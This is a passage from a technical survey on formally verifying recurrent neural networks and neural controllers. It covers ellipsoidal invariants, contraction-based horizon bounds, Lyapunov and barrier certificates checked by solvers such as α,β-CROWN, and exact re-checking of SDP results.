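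The box may also fail to be invariant. One example is the ReLU network with no input or bias whose weight matrix has rows (0.6, 0.6) and (−0.6, −0.6). The function V = h₁² + h₂² + h₁h₂ never increases, so the ellipse V ≤ 1 is invariant. Its box limits both units to 1.155 in absolute value. But if both units equal 1.155, which is a corner of the box, the next h₁ is 1.386, which is outside it. A solver therefore couldn't confirm the box by ordinary induction. The box is still a sound lemma for runs that start in the ellipse, but the solver has to rely on the certificate for it, so an error in P would invalidate the proof.

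Extra inequalities can recover some of the lost information. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument works for any direction c and gives

|cᵀh| ≤ √(cᵀP⁻¹c)

In the two-unit network, the direction b − a gives |b − a| ≤ 2, which removes the bad corner. The rows of W are especially useful directions because they determine the inputs to the ReLUs. In the network with weights of 0.6, the first ReLU receives 0.6(h₁ + h₂). The box limits this input to 1.386, but the ellipse limits it to 0.693. A solver that accepts convex quadratic constraints can also use the ellipsoid directly.

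### Ellipsoids in filters and control software

Digital filters in control software pose a similar problem. Consider the filter

X(t+1) = 1.5X(t) − 0.7Y(t) + x(t)

Y(t+1) = X(t)

with both variables starting at 0 and |x(t)| ≤ 1. It is a recurrent network with two units and no nonlinear activation. Interval propagation ignores the connection between X and Y, so its bounds grow without limit. The quantity E = X² − 1.5XY + 0.7Y² behaves much better. Without input, each update multiplies E by exactly 0.7. With input, √E is at most 0.837 times its previous value plus 1, so it never exceeds 6.12. The box formula then gives |X| ≤ 13.8 at every step. The true limit is about 9.3.

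*A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* builds such ellipses into a program analyser. For a filter with coefficients p and q in place of 1.5 and 0.7, where 0 < q < 1 and p² < 4q, the analyser tracks an upper bound on X² − pXY + qY². It allows for rounding errors and lowers the bound whenever the known intervals for X and Y imply a smaller one. *A Generic Ellipsoid Abstract Domain for Linear Time Invariant Systems* (Roux, Jobredeaux and colleagues) extends the idea to filters of any order and to linear controllers, using control theory to generate the ellipsoid automatically. *Formal Methods for the Analysis of Critical Control Systems Models* (Champion, Delmas and colleagues, 2013) combines quadratic invariants for a controller's numerical core with a backward analysis of the safety logic around it. Champion, Delmas and colleagues report that no other available technique could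 analyse their small example.

Khalife, Garoche and Farhood (2025), in *Formally Proving Invariant Systemic Properties of Control Programs Using Ghost Code*, apply the approach to larger controllers. They compute an ellipsoid with control-theoretic methods, then use an SMT solver to prove that the next state lies in the ellipsoid whenever the current state does, the external input is in its allowed range, and the uncertain part of the system satisfies a quadratic constraint. To allow for rounding, they prove that the exact next state lies in a slightly smaller ellipsoid.

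For a small unmanned aircraft whose controller has 16 state variables, the tools proved all 24 goals, and the hardest took about a minute. The published log for a second vehicle, with 12 state variables, is identical down to the millisecond, so one of the two logs was probably copied by mistake. In a hovercraft example, the simplified model is accurate only for heading errors below 30 degrees. Projecting the ellipsoid onto that variable, as in the box formula, gives a limit of 14.3 degrees, which is within that range. The framework allows the kind of quadratic constraint that describes ReLU and tanh, but none of the four examples is a neural network. Khalife and colleagues warn that their SMT solver sometimes fails to confirm an invariant that is mathematically valid.

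A recurrent network with ReLUs fits more directly into the framework of *Automatic Synthesis of k-Inductive Piecewise Quadratic Invariants for Switched Affine Control Programs* (Adjé and Garoche, 2015). The paper covers programs that apply a different affine update in each region of the state space, and in a ReLU network each on/off pattern defines such a region. The invariant uses a separate quadratic function for each region, so it can prove properties that no single ellipsoid can. The method also extends to relationships across k consecutive steps. The difficulty is the number of regions, which is four in the paper's running example but can reach 1,024 in a network with ten ReLUs, with about a million possible transitions between them. A linear program can identify transitions that never occur, but each candidate transition still needs its own check.

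The recurrent-network verifiers of Jacoby and colleagues, Hosseini and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all search for their own invariants, and none uses a lemma from a stability certificate. The results for filters and controllers therefore show only that the technique works on related systems.

### Constants that don't widen with time

In the big-M encoding of a ReLU, l and u must be true bounds on the number z that enters it. A certificate can provide one pair of bounds for all steps. For unit i, let Wᵢ and Uᵢ be the rows of W and U, and suppose that every input lies between −1 and 1. Then

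|zᵢ − bᵢ| ≤ √(WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ) + Σⱼ|Uᵢⱼ|

where bᵢ is the unit's bias. Every reachable state satisfies this inequality, so the resulting constants do not exclude any real run.

The filter shows how much this can help. Suppose a ReLU takes X as input and produces the network's output. The table compares upper bounds on X after different numbers of steps.

| Step | True maximum | Interval propagation | Certificate |
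|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 13.8 |
| 3 | 4.05 | 5.45 | 13.8 |
| 4 | 5.33 | 10.9 | 13.8 |
| 5 | 6.15 | 21.2 | 13.8 |
| 10 | 7.79 | 508 | 13.8 |

Interval propagation gives smaller bounds for the first four steps because it uses the known starting state. By step 10, its constants are so large that, when X = 0, the relaxed MILP allows an output of up to 254 instead of 0. With the certificate's constants, it allows at most 6.9. Both bounds are correct, so a tool can use the smaller one at each step. Linear bound propagation would be exact for X because the filter's loop contains no ReLU, but its running time grows with the square of the horizon.

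Hosseini and colleagues compute their constants by bound propagation. They also use the bounds for *adaptive splitting*, which finds each ReLU whose input provably never changes sign and fixes it as on or off, removing its binary variable. On the moon lander, propagation alone settled all queries for one and two steps but only one of the three queries for three steps. At longer horizons, the tighter constants and adaptive splitting account for the speed-up over the plain recursive MILP.

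A certificate could prove that some ReLUs are always on or always off, for all steps. If the output in the filter example is ReLU(X − 15), the bound of 13.8 proves that the ReLU is always off. Interval propagation proves this only for the first four steps. However, an ellipsoid centred at zero gives symmetric bounds on Wᵢh, so it can prove that a ReLU is always on or always off only if the bias is large enough to outweigh them. Interval propagation is not restricted to symmetric bounds. In the two-unit network, it proves that a is never negative and finds the exact maximum of a at each step.

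Certificates also don't help with the example that Hosseini and colleagues use to show how bounds widen. Its memory unit carries over its whole previous value, so two runs that start at different values can stay apart forever. The network is therefore not contracting, and no contraction certificate exists for it.

In an induction proof, a stability certificate can make it possible to use a MILP solver, as well as tighten the constants in the encoding. The induction step starts from an arbitrary state, which may be arbitrarily large, so no finite constants are valid without a further assumption. If the certificate provides a bounded invariant set, the proof can assume that the state lies in that set, which makes finite constants valid.

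Range bounds can also help tighten a certificate. Hashemi and colleagues use propagated ranges to narrow the slope bounds in their LMI. For a recurrent network, one could alternate between computing ranges and solving the LMI. An invariant box limits the slopes, the narrower slope bounds may give a smaller invariant ellipsoid, and that ellipsoid gives a smaller box. Each round is sound if the previous round has proved that the state stays in the box. The MILP-based verifiers for recurrent networks discussed so far, including the tool of Hosseini and colleagues, do not take constants from stability certificates, so it is unclear how much time doing so would save on trained networks.

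### Contraction and a shorter horizon

The effect of old states on a contracting network shrinks over time, so a solver can examine a short window of steps and treat everything before it as a small error. For unit a, a difference in the starting state halves at every step. The invariant interval keeps a within 2 of its initial value of 0, so starting the window from 0 instead of the true state changes a by at most 2 · 0.5^k after k steps.

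For k = 5 and any step t later than 5, we can compare the actual run with an imaginary run that has a = 0 at step t − 5 and then receives the same five inputs. By step t, the two differ by at most 2 · 0.5⁵ = 0.0625. The imaginary run is a five-step run from the initial state, so the solver's five-step maximum of 1.9375 applies to it. So a(t) in the actual run is at most 1.9375 + 0.0625 = 2. The solver has checked the first five steps directly, so a ≤ 2 holds at every step.

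This example assumes a ≤ 2 at step t − 5, the bound it sets out to prove. The assumption is valid because the invariant interval already proves that bound, but the solver then adds nothing new. The argument also works without the invariant interval. If a ≤ R at step t − 5, then a(t) ≤ 1.9375 + R/32, which is at most R when R ≥ 1.9375/(1 − 1/32) = 2. R = 2 also bounds a over the first five steps, so a ≤ 2 follows by induction from contraction and the five-step maximum alone.

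For a general network, suppose that two runs under the same inputs satisfy

|Δh(t+k)| ≤ K ρ^k |Δh(t)|

and that every reachable state lies within distance R of the initial state. Let mₖ be the largest value of an output cᵀh within the first k steps. Then, at every step,

cᵀh(t) ≤ mₖ + |c| K R ρ^k

To bring the last term down to a chosen tolerance ε, the window must satisfy

k ≥ ln(|c|KR/ε) / ln(1/ρ)

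The solver's result improves on the certificate if the certificate is loose. In the filter example, the certificate gives X ≤ 13.8. A 10-step window lowers this bound to 7.79 + 2.32 = 10.1, and a 20-step window lowers it to 9.4, close to the true limit of about 9.3. If the solver finds a violation within the window, it is real, because the run starts from the true initial state. For example, the claim a ≤ 1.99 fails at step 8. If the network is contracting and the solver can finish, a long enough window proves any bound that the output stays below by a fixed margin.

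The required window grows quickly as ρ approaches 1. The table uses |c| = K = 1, R = 2 and ε = 0.0625, as in the example with unit a.

| Contraction factor ρ | Steps needed | Binary variables for 64 ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 320 |
| 0.9 | 33 | 2,112 |
| 0.99 | 345 | 22,080 |
| 0.999 | 3,465 | 221,760 |

For ρ close to 1, ln(1/ρ) is approximately 1 − ρ, so halving the distance between ρ and 1 roughly doubles the window. A large K matters less because the window grows only with the logarithm of K. For the two-unit network, the certificate with ρ = 0.5 has K ≈ 4.3, which adds about two steps. The moon-lander experiments reached ten steps with 64 recurrent units. With the values in the table, a ten-step window would be enough only if ρ were at most 0.71. Networks that need long memories are likely to have ρ much closer to 1.

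The argument also requires that the same input limits apply at every step. If they change, as in the dot-motion task, the solver has to check windows at different times separately. In a closed loop, two runs with different states generally produce different actions and so receive different inputs. The certificate must then show that the combined system of network and environment contracts, not only the network.

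Hosseini and colleagues' search for a maximal invariant uses the same forgetting without calculating a contraction rate. In the two-unit network, with both units initially between 0 and 100, the search needs 11 updates to prove b ≤ 2.1, as the contraction factor predicts. The excess of a over 2 is at most 98 at the start and halves with each update, so a is below 2.1 after ten updates, and b is below 2.1 one update later.

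Finite-horizon sensitivity bounds also depend on stability to hold for longer sequences. Hamelbeck and Schiffer note that if the effect of a disturbance does not fade, there may be no Lipschitz bound that holds for every horizon. They therefore trained their networks under a stability constraint.

### Widening a simulated run

Contraction can also turn a single simulation into a proof about nearby runs. Suppose that unit a starts at 1 and every input is 0.5, so that a stays at 1. Now let the starting value differ by up to 0.5 and each input by up to 0.1. After t steps, the distance from the simulated run is at most

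0.5 · 0.5^t + 0.2(1 − 0.5^t)

After three steps this is 0.2375, so every such run has a(3) between 0.7625 and 1.2375. If every value in this widened interval satisfies the property, so does every such run.

To prove a property for all inputs, the widened runs must together cover every allowed sequence. Every allowed input is within 0.1 of one of ten values, from −0.9 to 0.9 in steps of 0.2, so covering five steps requires 10⁵ = 100,000 simulations. The highest value they reach is 1.744, and widening it by 0.194 gives the exact five-step maximum of 1.9375. A MILP solver finds the same maximum without enumerating the sequences. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of uncertain quantities, so simulation is more practical when only a few quantities, such as the starting state, are uncertain.

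Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Neural Networks*, combine stability and simulation on a recurrent network, but they use random sampling instead of widening each run. They trained an LSTM with five cells to predict the acidity in a chemical process and enforced a condition that guarantees input-to-state stability. This condition gives an explicit bound on the state, but they warn that the bound may be very loose. They therefore simulated random runs of 2,000 steps each. To show with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ that at most 1% of runs exceed the largest output seen, they needed

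(2/0.01) · (ln 10⁶ + 1) ≈ 2,964 runs

The largest outputs in these simulations were close to those of the simulated chemical process. In a later survey, Bonassi and colleagues consider this kind of sampling theoretically justified only if both the network and the real process are input-to-state stable. The guarantee is statistical and covers only inputs drawn from the chosen distribution, so an unusual input could still produce a larger output.

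The stability condition also restricts what the LSTM can remember. It requires (1 + o)f < 1, where f and o are upper bounds on the forget and output gates. Since o is always at least 0.5, f must be less than 2/3. The forget gate therefore removes more than a third of the stored memory at every step. The trained network still reproduced the process with a reported fit of 98%, but a task that requires a cell to hold a value for hundreds of steps would be much harder.

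## Using solvers to find and check stability certificates

An SDP can search only for certificates of a fixed form, usually a quadratic function V, and some stable networks have no certificate of that form. Alternatively, a learning algorithm can propose a candidate function, often a small neural network, and a solver can search for a state where the candidate fails. Researchers have mostly tested this method on feed-forward controllers. It also works for recurrent networks, but the solver then has to search over the hidden state as well.

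### Proposing, checking and correcting a candidate

The usual target is a *Lyapunov function*, a function V that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every update. The quadratic V in a stability LMI is one example. For other kinds of V, the search runs in a loop known as *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* (CEGIS):

1. The learner trains V on sampled states, with a penalty wherever V is not positive or does not fall after an update.
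2. The solver searches the whole region of interest for a state that violates either condition.
3. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its training data and trains V again.
4. If it proves that there is none, V is a certificate.

A very small recurrent network can illustrate the loop. The network with updates h₁(t+1) = ReLU(h₂(t)) and h₂(t+1) = ReLU(−h₁(t)) reaches zero within three steps, but no quadratic V falls at every step. Let the candidate be a network with four ReLUs:

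V(h) = p₁ReLU(h₁) + p₂ReLU(−h₁) + p₃ReLU(h₂) + p₄ReLU(−h₂)

All four weights start at 1. After each counterexample, the learner raises the weights until V falls by at least 1 at every counterexample found so far.

| Weights p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | Counterexample | V before and after the update | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | (−1, 0), which moves to (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | raise p₂ to 2 |
| 1, 2, 1, 1 | (0, 1), which moves to (1, 0) | 1 and 1 | raise p₃ to 2 and p₂ to 3 |
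| 1, 3, 2, 1 | none | – | stop with a proof |

With the last set of weights, V falls by exactly |h₁| + |h₂| at every update, which is positive for every state except zero.

A realistic V has far more weights, and correcting it at one state can make it fail at another. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn note in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* that such correction loops are not guaranteed to converge. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) add in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that the loop often needs a specially designed starting point and may produce a V that is hard to verify.

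Their alternative is *certified training*. The learner divides the region into boxes, and the verifier computes a guaranteed lower bound on the margin by which the condition holds on each box. Gradient descent can raise these bounds because they depend smoothly enough on the weights of V and of the controller. If a bound stays below zero, the learner splits the box and continues. For a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane under a feed-forward controller, this gave a model that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

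### The equilibrium and the certified region

At the equilibrium, V is zero both before and after the update, so the condition holds with no margin, which causes trouble for approximate solvers. For example, suppose a single linear unit halves its value at every step, and V = h². On the box from 0.75 to 1, V is at least 0.5625 before the update and at most 0.25 after it, which proves the decrease. On a box from 0 to u, V is at least 0 before the update and at most 0.25u² after it, so simple interval bounds can't prove the decrease. Splitting the box always leaves a smaller one that touches zero, where the bounds fail again. If the user excludes all states with |h| < 0.01, seven halvings of the box from 0 to 1 are enough, because the remaining box that touches zero then lies inside the excluded region.

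The proof then does not cover the core. In the continuous-time version that Li and colleagues describe, the user picks two levels c₁ < c₂ and checks only the states between them. If the check succeeds, every run starting with V ≤ c₂ reaches the set V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there. Convergence to the equilibrium needs a separate argument. For example, if no ReLU switches inside the core, the network is linear there and its eigenvalues determine whether runs converge.

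A small tolerance has a similar effect. One of the tutorial's examples asks the verifier to prove

V(next) ≤ 0.9V(now) + 10⁻⁶

Applying this inequality repeatedly shows that V eventually falls to about 10⁻⁵, but it doesn't show that V reaches zero.

The solver also needs a bounded region to search. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues use, accepts only boxes of states, and a state can leave a box even while V falls. The earlier ReLU network without input, whose weight matrix has rows (0.6, 0.6) and (−0.6, −0.6), is an example with V = h₁² + h₂² + h₁h₂. From the corner (1, 1) of the box where both units lie between −1 and 1, the network moves to (1.2, 0), outside the box, although V falls from 3 to 1.44.

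The remedy is to certify only the states with V < ρ for some level ρ. For every state in the box, the verifier must then prove that one of two things is true:

- V ≥ ρ, so the state lies outside the certified region.
- V falls by at least a fixed fraction κ, and the next state is in the box.

A run that starts in the certified region then stays in it, because V never rises back to ρ. In the example, ρ = 0.75 is the largest level whose ellipse fits inside the box. The corner (1, 1) has V = 3, so the condition does not apply there, and the ellipse covers 68% of the box. The network converges from every starting state, so the other 32% is left out because of the choice of box and V. If the condition holds for one ρ, it also holds for every smaller one, so a binary search can find the largest level that the verifier can prove.

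### Contraction and barriers

A contraction check compares two runs, so its counterexamples are pairs of states. Li and colleagues write the second state as h + Δ and search over h and Δ together. With Δ′ for the difference after the update, the condition is

Δ′ᵀ M(h′) Δ′ ≤ ρ² Δᵀ M(h) Δ

where h′ is the next state and ρ is now the contraction factor. The matrix M plays the role of P in the contraction LMI, but it may vary from state to state and may come from a neural network. On a connected region that no run leaves, it is enough to check small Δ, because a path between two distant states divides into short pieces. The price is a slightly slower guaranteed rate. For a recurrent network with n hidden units and m inputs, the search covers 2n + m numbers, since both runs receive the same unknown input.

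A *barrier function* proves safety instead of convergence. It is a function B that is non-negative on a set of safe states and satisfies a condition that prevents a run from leaving that set. For unit a of the two-unit network, B = 2 − a works. If a is between 0 and 2 and |x| ≤ 1, the next value of a is at most 0.5a + 1, so B is at least half its previous value and never becomes negative. The continuous-time condition in the tutorial similarly limits how fast B may fall. The condition does not involve an equilibrium, so there is no core to exclude.

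### How the checkers compare

The most recent comparison is the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, in which two benchmarks encode certificate conditions. The first, cersyve, contains safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Each network includes both the machine's dynamics and the controller, so a verifier can treat the whole condition as a property of one feed-forward network. In the second, lsnc_relu, the verifier checks whether a Lyapunov condition holds for a quadrotor with six state variables. Each query covers a ring of states, c₁ < V < c₂, where V is the Lyapunov function, and leaves out the core, where V ≤ c₁.

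| Tool | cersyve: proved / refuted (12 queries) | lsnc_relu: proved / refuted (80 queries) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 6 / 6 | 68 / 12 |
| Vibecheck | 6 / 6 | 68 / 12 |
| NeuralSAT | 6 / 6 | no results |
| PyRAT | 5 / 6 | 0 / 8 |
| CORA | 5 / 6 | no results |
| NNV | 1 / 4 | 0 / 9 |

The time limits averaged roughly 90 seconds per query for cersyve and less than half a minute for lsnc_relu, so the best tools can now decide conditions of this size quickly. Finding a violation was much easier than proving that none exists. PyRAT and NNV found most of the 12 violations in lsnc_relu but proved none of the 68 true conditions. Vibecheck, which came second overall, is largely the work of Claude Code, the AI its developers used to build it in two months.

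Two features of the lsnc_relu benchmark limit how far its results generalize. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark and trained its controller and V by certified training, which favours verifiers whose bounds are similar to those used in training. The benchmark also models the quadrotor's dynamics with a small ReLU network that approximates the real equations, so the proofs cover only that approximation.

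Neither benchmark has a hidden state, so these results provide no evidence about certificates for networks with memory.

α,β-CROWN works in stages. It first uses gradient descent to look for a violation. If that fails, it computes linear bounds over the whole box, and if they are too loose, it splits the box and repeats the process on the parts. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once. The tool splits either the longest side or the side along which the linear bound changes most. It can work with any function that consists of supported operations, including tanh, sines and products, so it doesn't need the machine's equations to be piecewise linear.

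A branch-and-bound check can also cover uncertainty in the machine's physical parameters. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) treats the uncertain parameters as extra search variables. If the structure of the equations allows it, checking the extreme parameter values is enough; otherwise, branch and bound has to split the parameter ranges too.

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses the structure of V to simplify the check. If V is a ReLU network, it divides the state space into regions with flat faces and is linear within each one. The paper's tool, also called Hyperlyve, lists all the regions and checks them in parallel. V takes its smallest value on each region at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to tell whether V is positive. For the decrease condition, the slope of V is constant within each region, so branch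 and bound only has to deal with the machine's equations. Hyperlyve checks these exactly instead of replacing them with a piecewise-linear approximation.

One of their examples is the system

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂,  dx₂/dt = −x₂

which is stable but has no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree. A candidate V with eight ReLUs divided the square from −10 to 10 into 16 regions. Hyperlyve found violations in ten of them, and the learner used these to improve V. Yarbrough and colleagues report that their tool lists regions more than 150 times faster than competing tools. They also prove that checking a ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as proving an ordinary property of a ReLU network.

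SMT solvers such as dReal can handle smooth functions directly, up to a small numerical tolerance. Near the equilibrium, the certificate decreases by less than this tolerance, so the solver can report a violation that doesn't exist. This is another reason to exclude a core around the equilibrium from the check. Li and colleagues argue that SMT and MILP solvers usually scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors.

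Schwan and colleagues use a different V, which requires no training. They study neural networks that imitate a model predictive controller, and the cost J of that controller's best plan from the current state serves as V. To test the network, a solver minimises

J(now) − J(next) − ε|s|²

over all states s in the region, where "next" is the state after the network's action. If the minimum is not negative, J falls at every step. The minus sign before J(next) causes a difficulty, because the solver could make the expression smaller by choosing an expensive plan for the next state. Schwan and colleagues prevent this by adding the conditions that make a plan optimal, with a binary variable for each inequality. The result is a mixed-integer quadratic program, a MILP with a quadratic objective. The objective here is also non-convex, which makes the problem considerably harder than an ordinary MILP.

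In a test on a power converter with two state variables, the method proved that a small feed-forward controller keeps the converter stable. The controller runs in under 28 microseconds on a cheap microcontroller. Another controller, with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, imitates a robust controller that tolerates errors of up to 0.1 in its actions. The argument for this network is simpler, because a MILP showed that its error is at most 0.073, which is within that tolerance. In another two-variable example, an earlier method based on Lipschitz constants required an error below 0.001 to prove convergence to the equilibrium. None of the networks was that accurate, but the quadratic program proved stability for many of them.

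For the first converter controller, however, Schwan and colleagues compute only an outer limit on the stable region. This limit contains every state in the certified region but may also contain states outside it. To confirm that a particular starting state is safe, a user needs an inner limit, such as the set V < ρ that α,β-CROWN certifies.

### Conditions over several steps

With *k-inductive barrier certificates*, a simple function that fails a one-step condition can still prove the property over several steps. In one version, B must be negative at every unsafe state, and the solver proves by k-induction that B ≥ 0 at every step. The earlier 2-induction proof of b ≤ 2 has this form, with B = 2 − b.

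Another version allows B to become negative temporarily. For the network with weights of 0.6, B = 1 − max(|h₁|, |h₂|) is nonnegative exactly when the state is in the box from −1 to 1. The box is not invariant. After one update from any state in it, at most one unit is positive, and its value is at most 1.2. After two updates, the value is at most 0.72. Every run that starts in the box is therefore back in it after two steps and never exceeds 1.2 in between. This proves the bound of 1.2 for all time without a search for an invariant ellipse.

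The same relaxation works for Lyapunov functions. In the network that reaches zero within three steps, h₁² + h₂² stays the same when the state moves from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), so the function fails the one-step condition. Over three steps it always falls to zero, so it passes with k = 3. The relaxation allows a simpler function, but the solver has to encode k copies of the update. If the network receives inputs, the proof must also cover every allowed sequence of k inputs.

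### Checking the network and the machine separately

Invariants for closed loops raise a practical problem. A network verifier may not be able to process the machine's behaviour, which can include arbitrary logic or random choices, while an SMT solver may not be able to process a large network. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, split the check in two. They look for a *bridge*, a statement that connects the two halves of the proof:

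1. If the state satisfies the invariant, the state and the network's action satisfy the bridge.
2. If the state and the action satisfy the bridge, the machine's next state satisfies the invariant.

A network verifier handles the first part and an SMT solver the second. Their example is a counter s that should stay between 0 and 3. The network outputs −1 to add one to the counter and 1 to reset it to zero. A bridge that only lists the possible actions is too weak, because it allows the action −1 when s = 3, which would take the counter to 4. The proof needs a bridge that connects actions to states, with −1 if s is between 0 and 2 and 1 if s is 3. The unconditional test of Hosseini and Lomuscio is too weak for the same reason, because it combines every safe state with every possible action.

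Zhou and Tripakis build the bridge automatically. They start with the whole invariant as one piece and use the network verifier to bound the actions in that piece. If the SMT solver can't prove that these actions are safe, they split the piece and try again. If the solver proves that every state in a piece leaves the invariant, the invariant is false. The splitting isn't guaranteed to end, but it did in all their experiments. The method took seconds for feed-forward networks of up to 2 × 1,024 neurons, while a single combined check exceeded its one-hour limit for every network larger than 2 × 56.

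For a recurrent controller, the invariant and the bridge would also have to describe the hidden state. The network verifier would have to bound the next value of every hidden unit as well as the action, and the SMT solver would need those bounds to prove that the invariant still holds. For a controller with one action and 64 hidden units, the verifier would have to bound 65 outputs instead of one, which would remove much of the advantage of splitting the proof.

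### What the hidden state adds to the search

A Lyapunov function V for a closed loop with memory depends on both the machine's state and the network's hidden state. The table shows how this affects the search when the machine has six state variables, as in the quadrotor benchmark. The third column gives the number of boxes after halving every side once. The fourth gives the largest number of linear regions for a V with one layer of 64 ReLUs that all switch at the equilibrium.

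| Controller | Search variables | Boxes after one halving | Regions of V | Variables for contraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 6 | 64 | 15 million | 12 |
| 16 hidden units | 22 | 4.2 million | 10¹⁷ | 44 |
| 64 hidden units | 70 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 140 |

These are worst cases. A verifier that splits only the most sensitive sides may need far fewer boxes, and α,β-CROWN can also split the input ranges of individual ReLUs instead of splitting the state. But the experiments of Li and colleagues, Zhou and Tripakis, and Schwan and colleagues do not include a controller with memory, so they do not show how close a trained recurrent network would come to these limits. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* covers closed loops with memory, but it computes reachable sets instead of searching for a Lyapunov function. It represents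 sets of states as hybrid zonotopes, which combine continuous and binary variables.

The user also has to choose a box for the hidden state. A machine's position or speed has a physical range, but a hidden unit usually has no physical meaning. A box that is too small may exclude states the network can reach, and one that is too large loosens the bounds. An invariant ellipsoid from an SDP can supply a suitable box. If the machine is linear, an SDP may also make the rest of the search unnecessary. For six state variables and 64 hidden units, the gain LMI has about 2,550 unknowns and takes about two seconds to solve by the earlier estimate.

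### Re-checking an SDP's answer exactly

An SDP solver works in floating-point arithmetic, so a matrix that it reports as negative definite may not be. This matters most when the solver minimises the gain bound γ, because the optimum lies on the boundary where the matrix stops being negative definite. For unit a with P = 2 and Λ = 2, the matrix in the gain LMI is negative definite exactly when the pivots from Gaussian elimination on its negative are all positive. These pivots are 1, 1 and γ² − 4. If rounding makes the solver return γ² = 3.99999999, the last pivot is negative and the proof is invalid. The user can fix this by loosening the bound slightly, converting P, Λ and γ² to fractions, and repeating the elimination in exact arithmetic. With γ² = 4.01, the last pivot is exactly 1/100, which proves a gain of at most about 2.0025. Floating-point weights are already exact fractions, so the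 trained network does not have to change. Elimination takes on the order of n³ operations, though the fractions grow longer as it proceeds. With this check, the user has to trust only the short program that computes the pivots, not the SDP solver.
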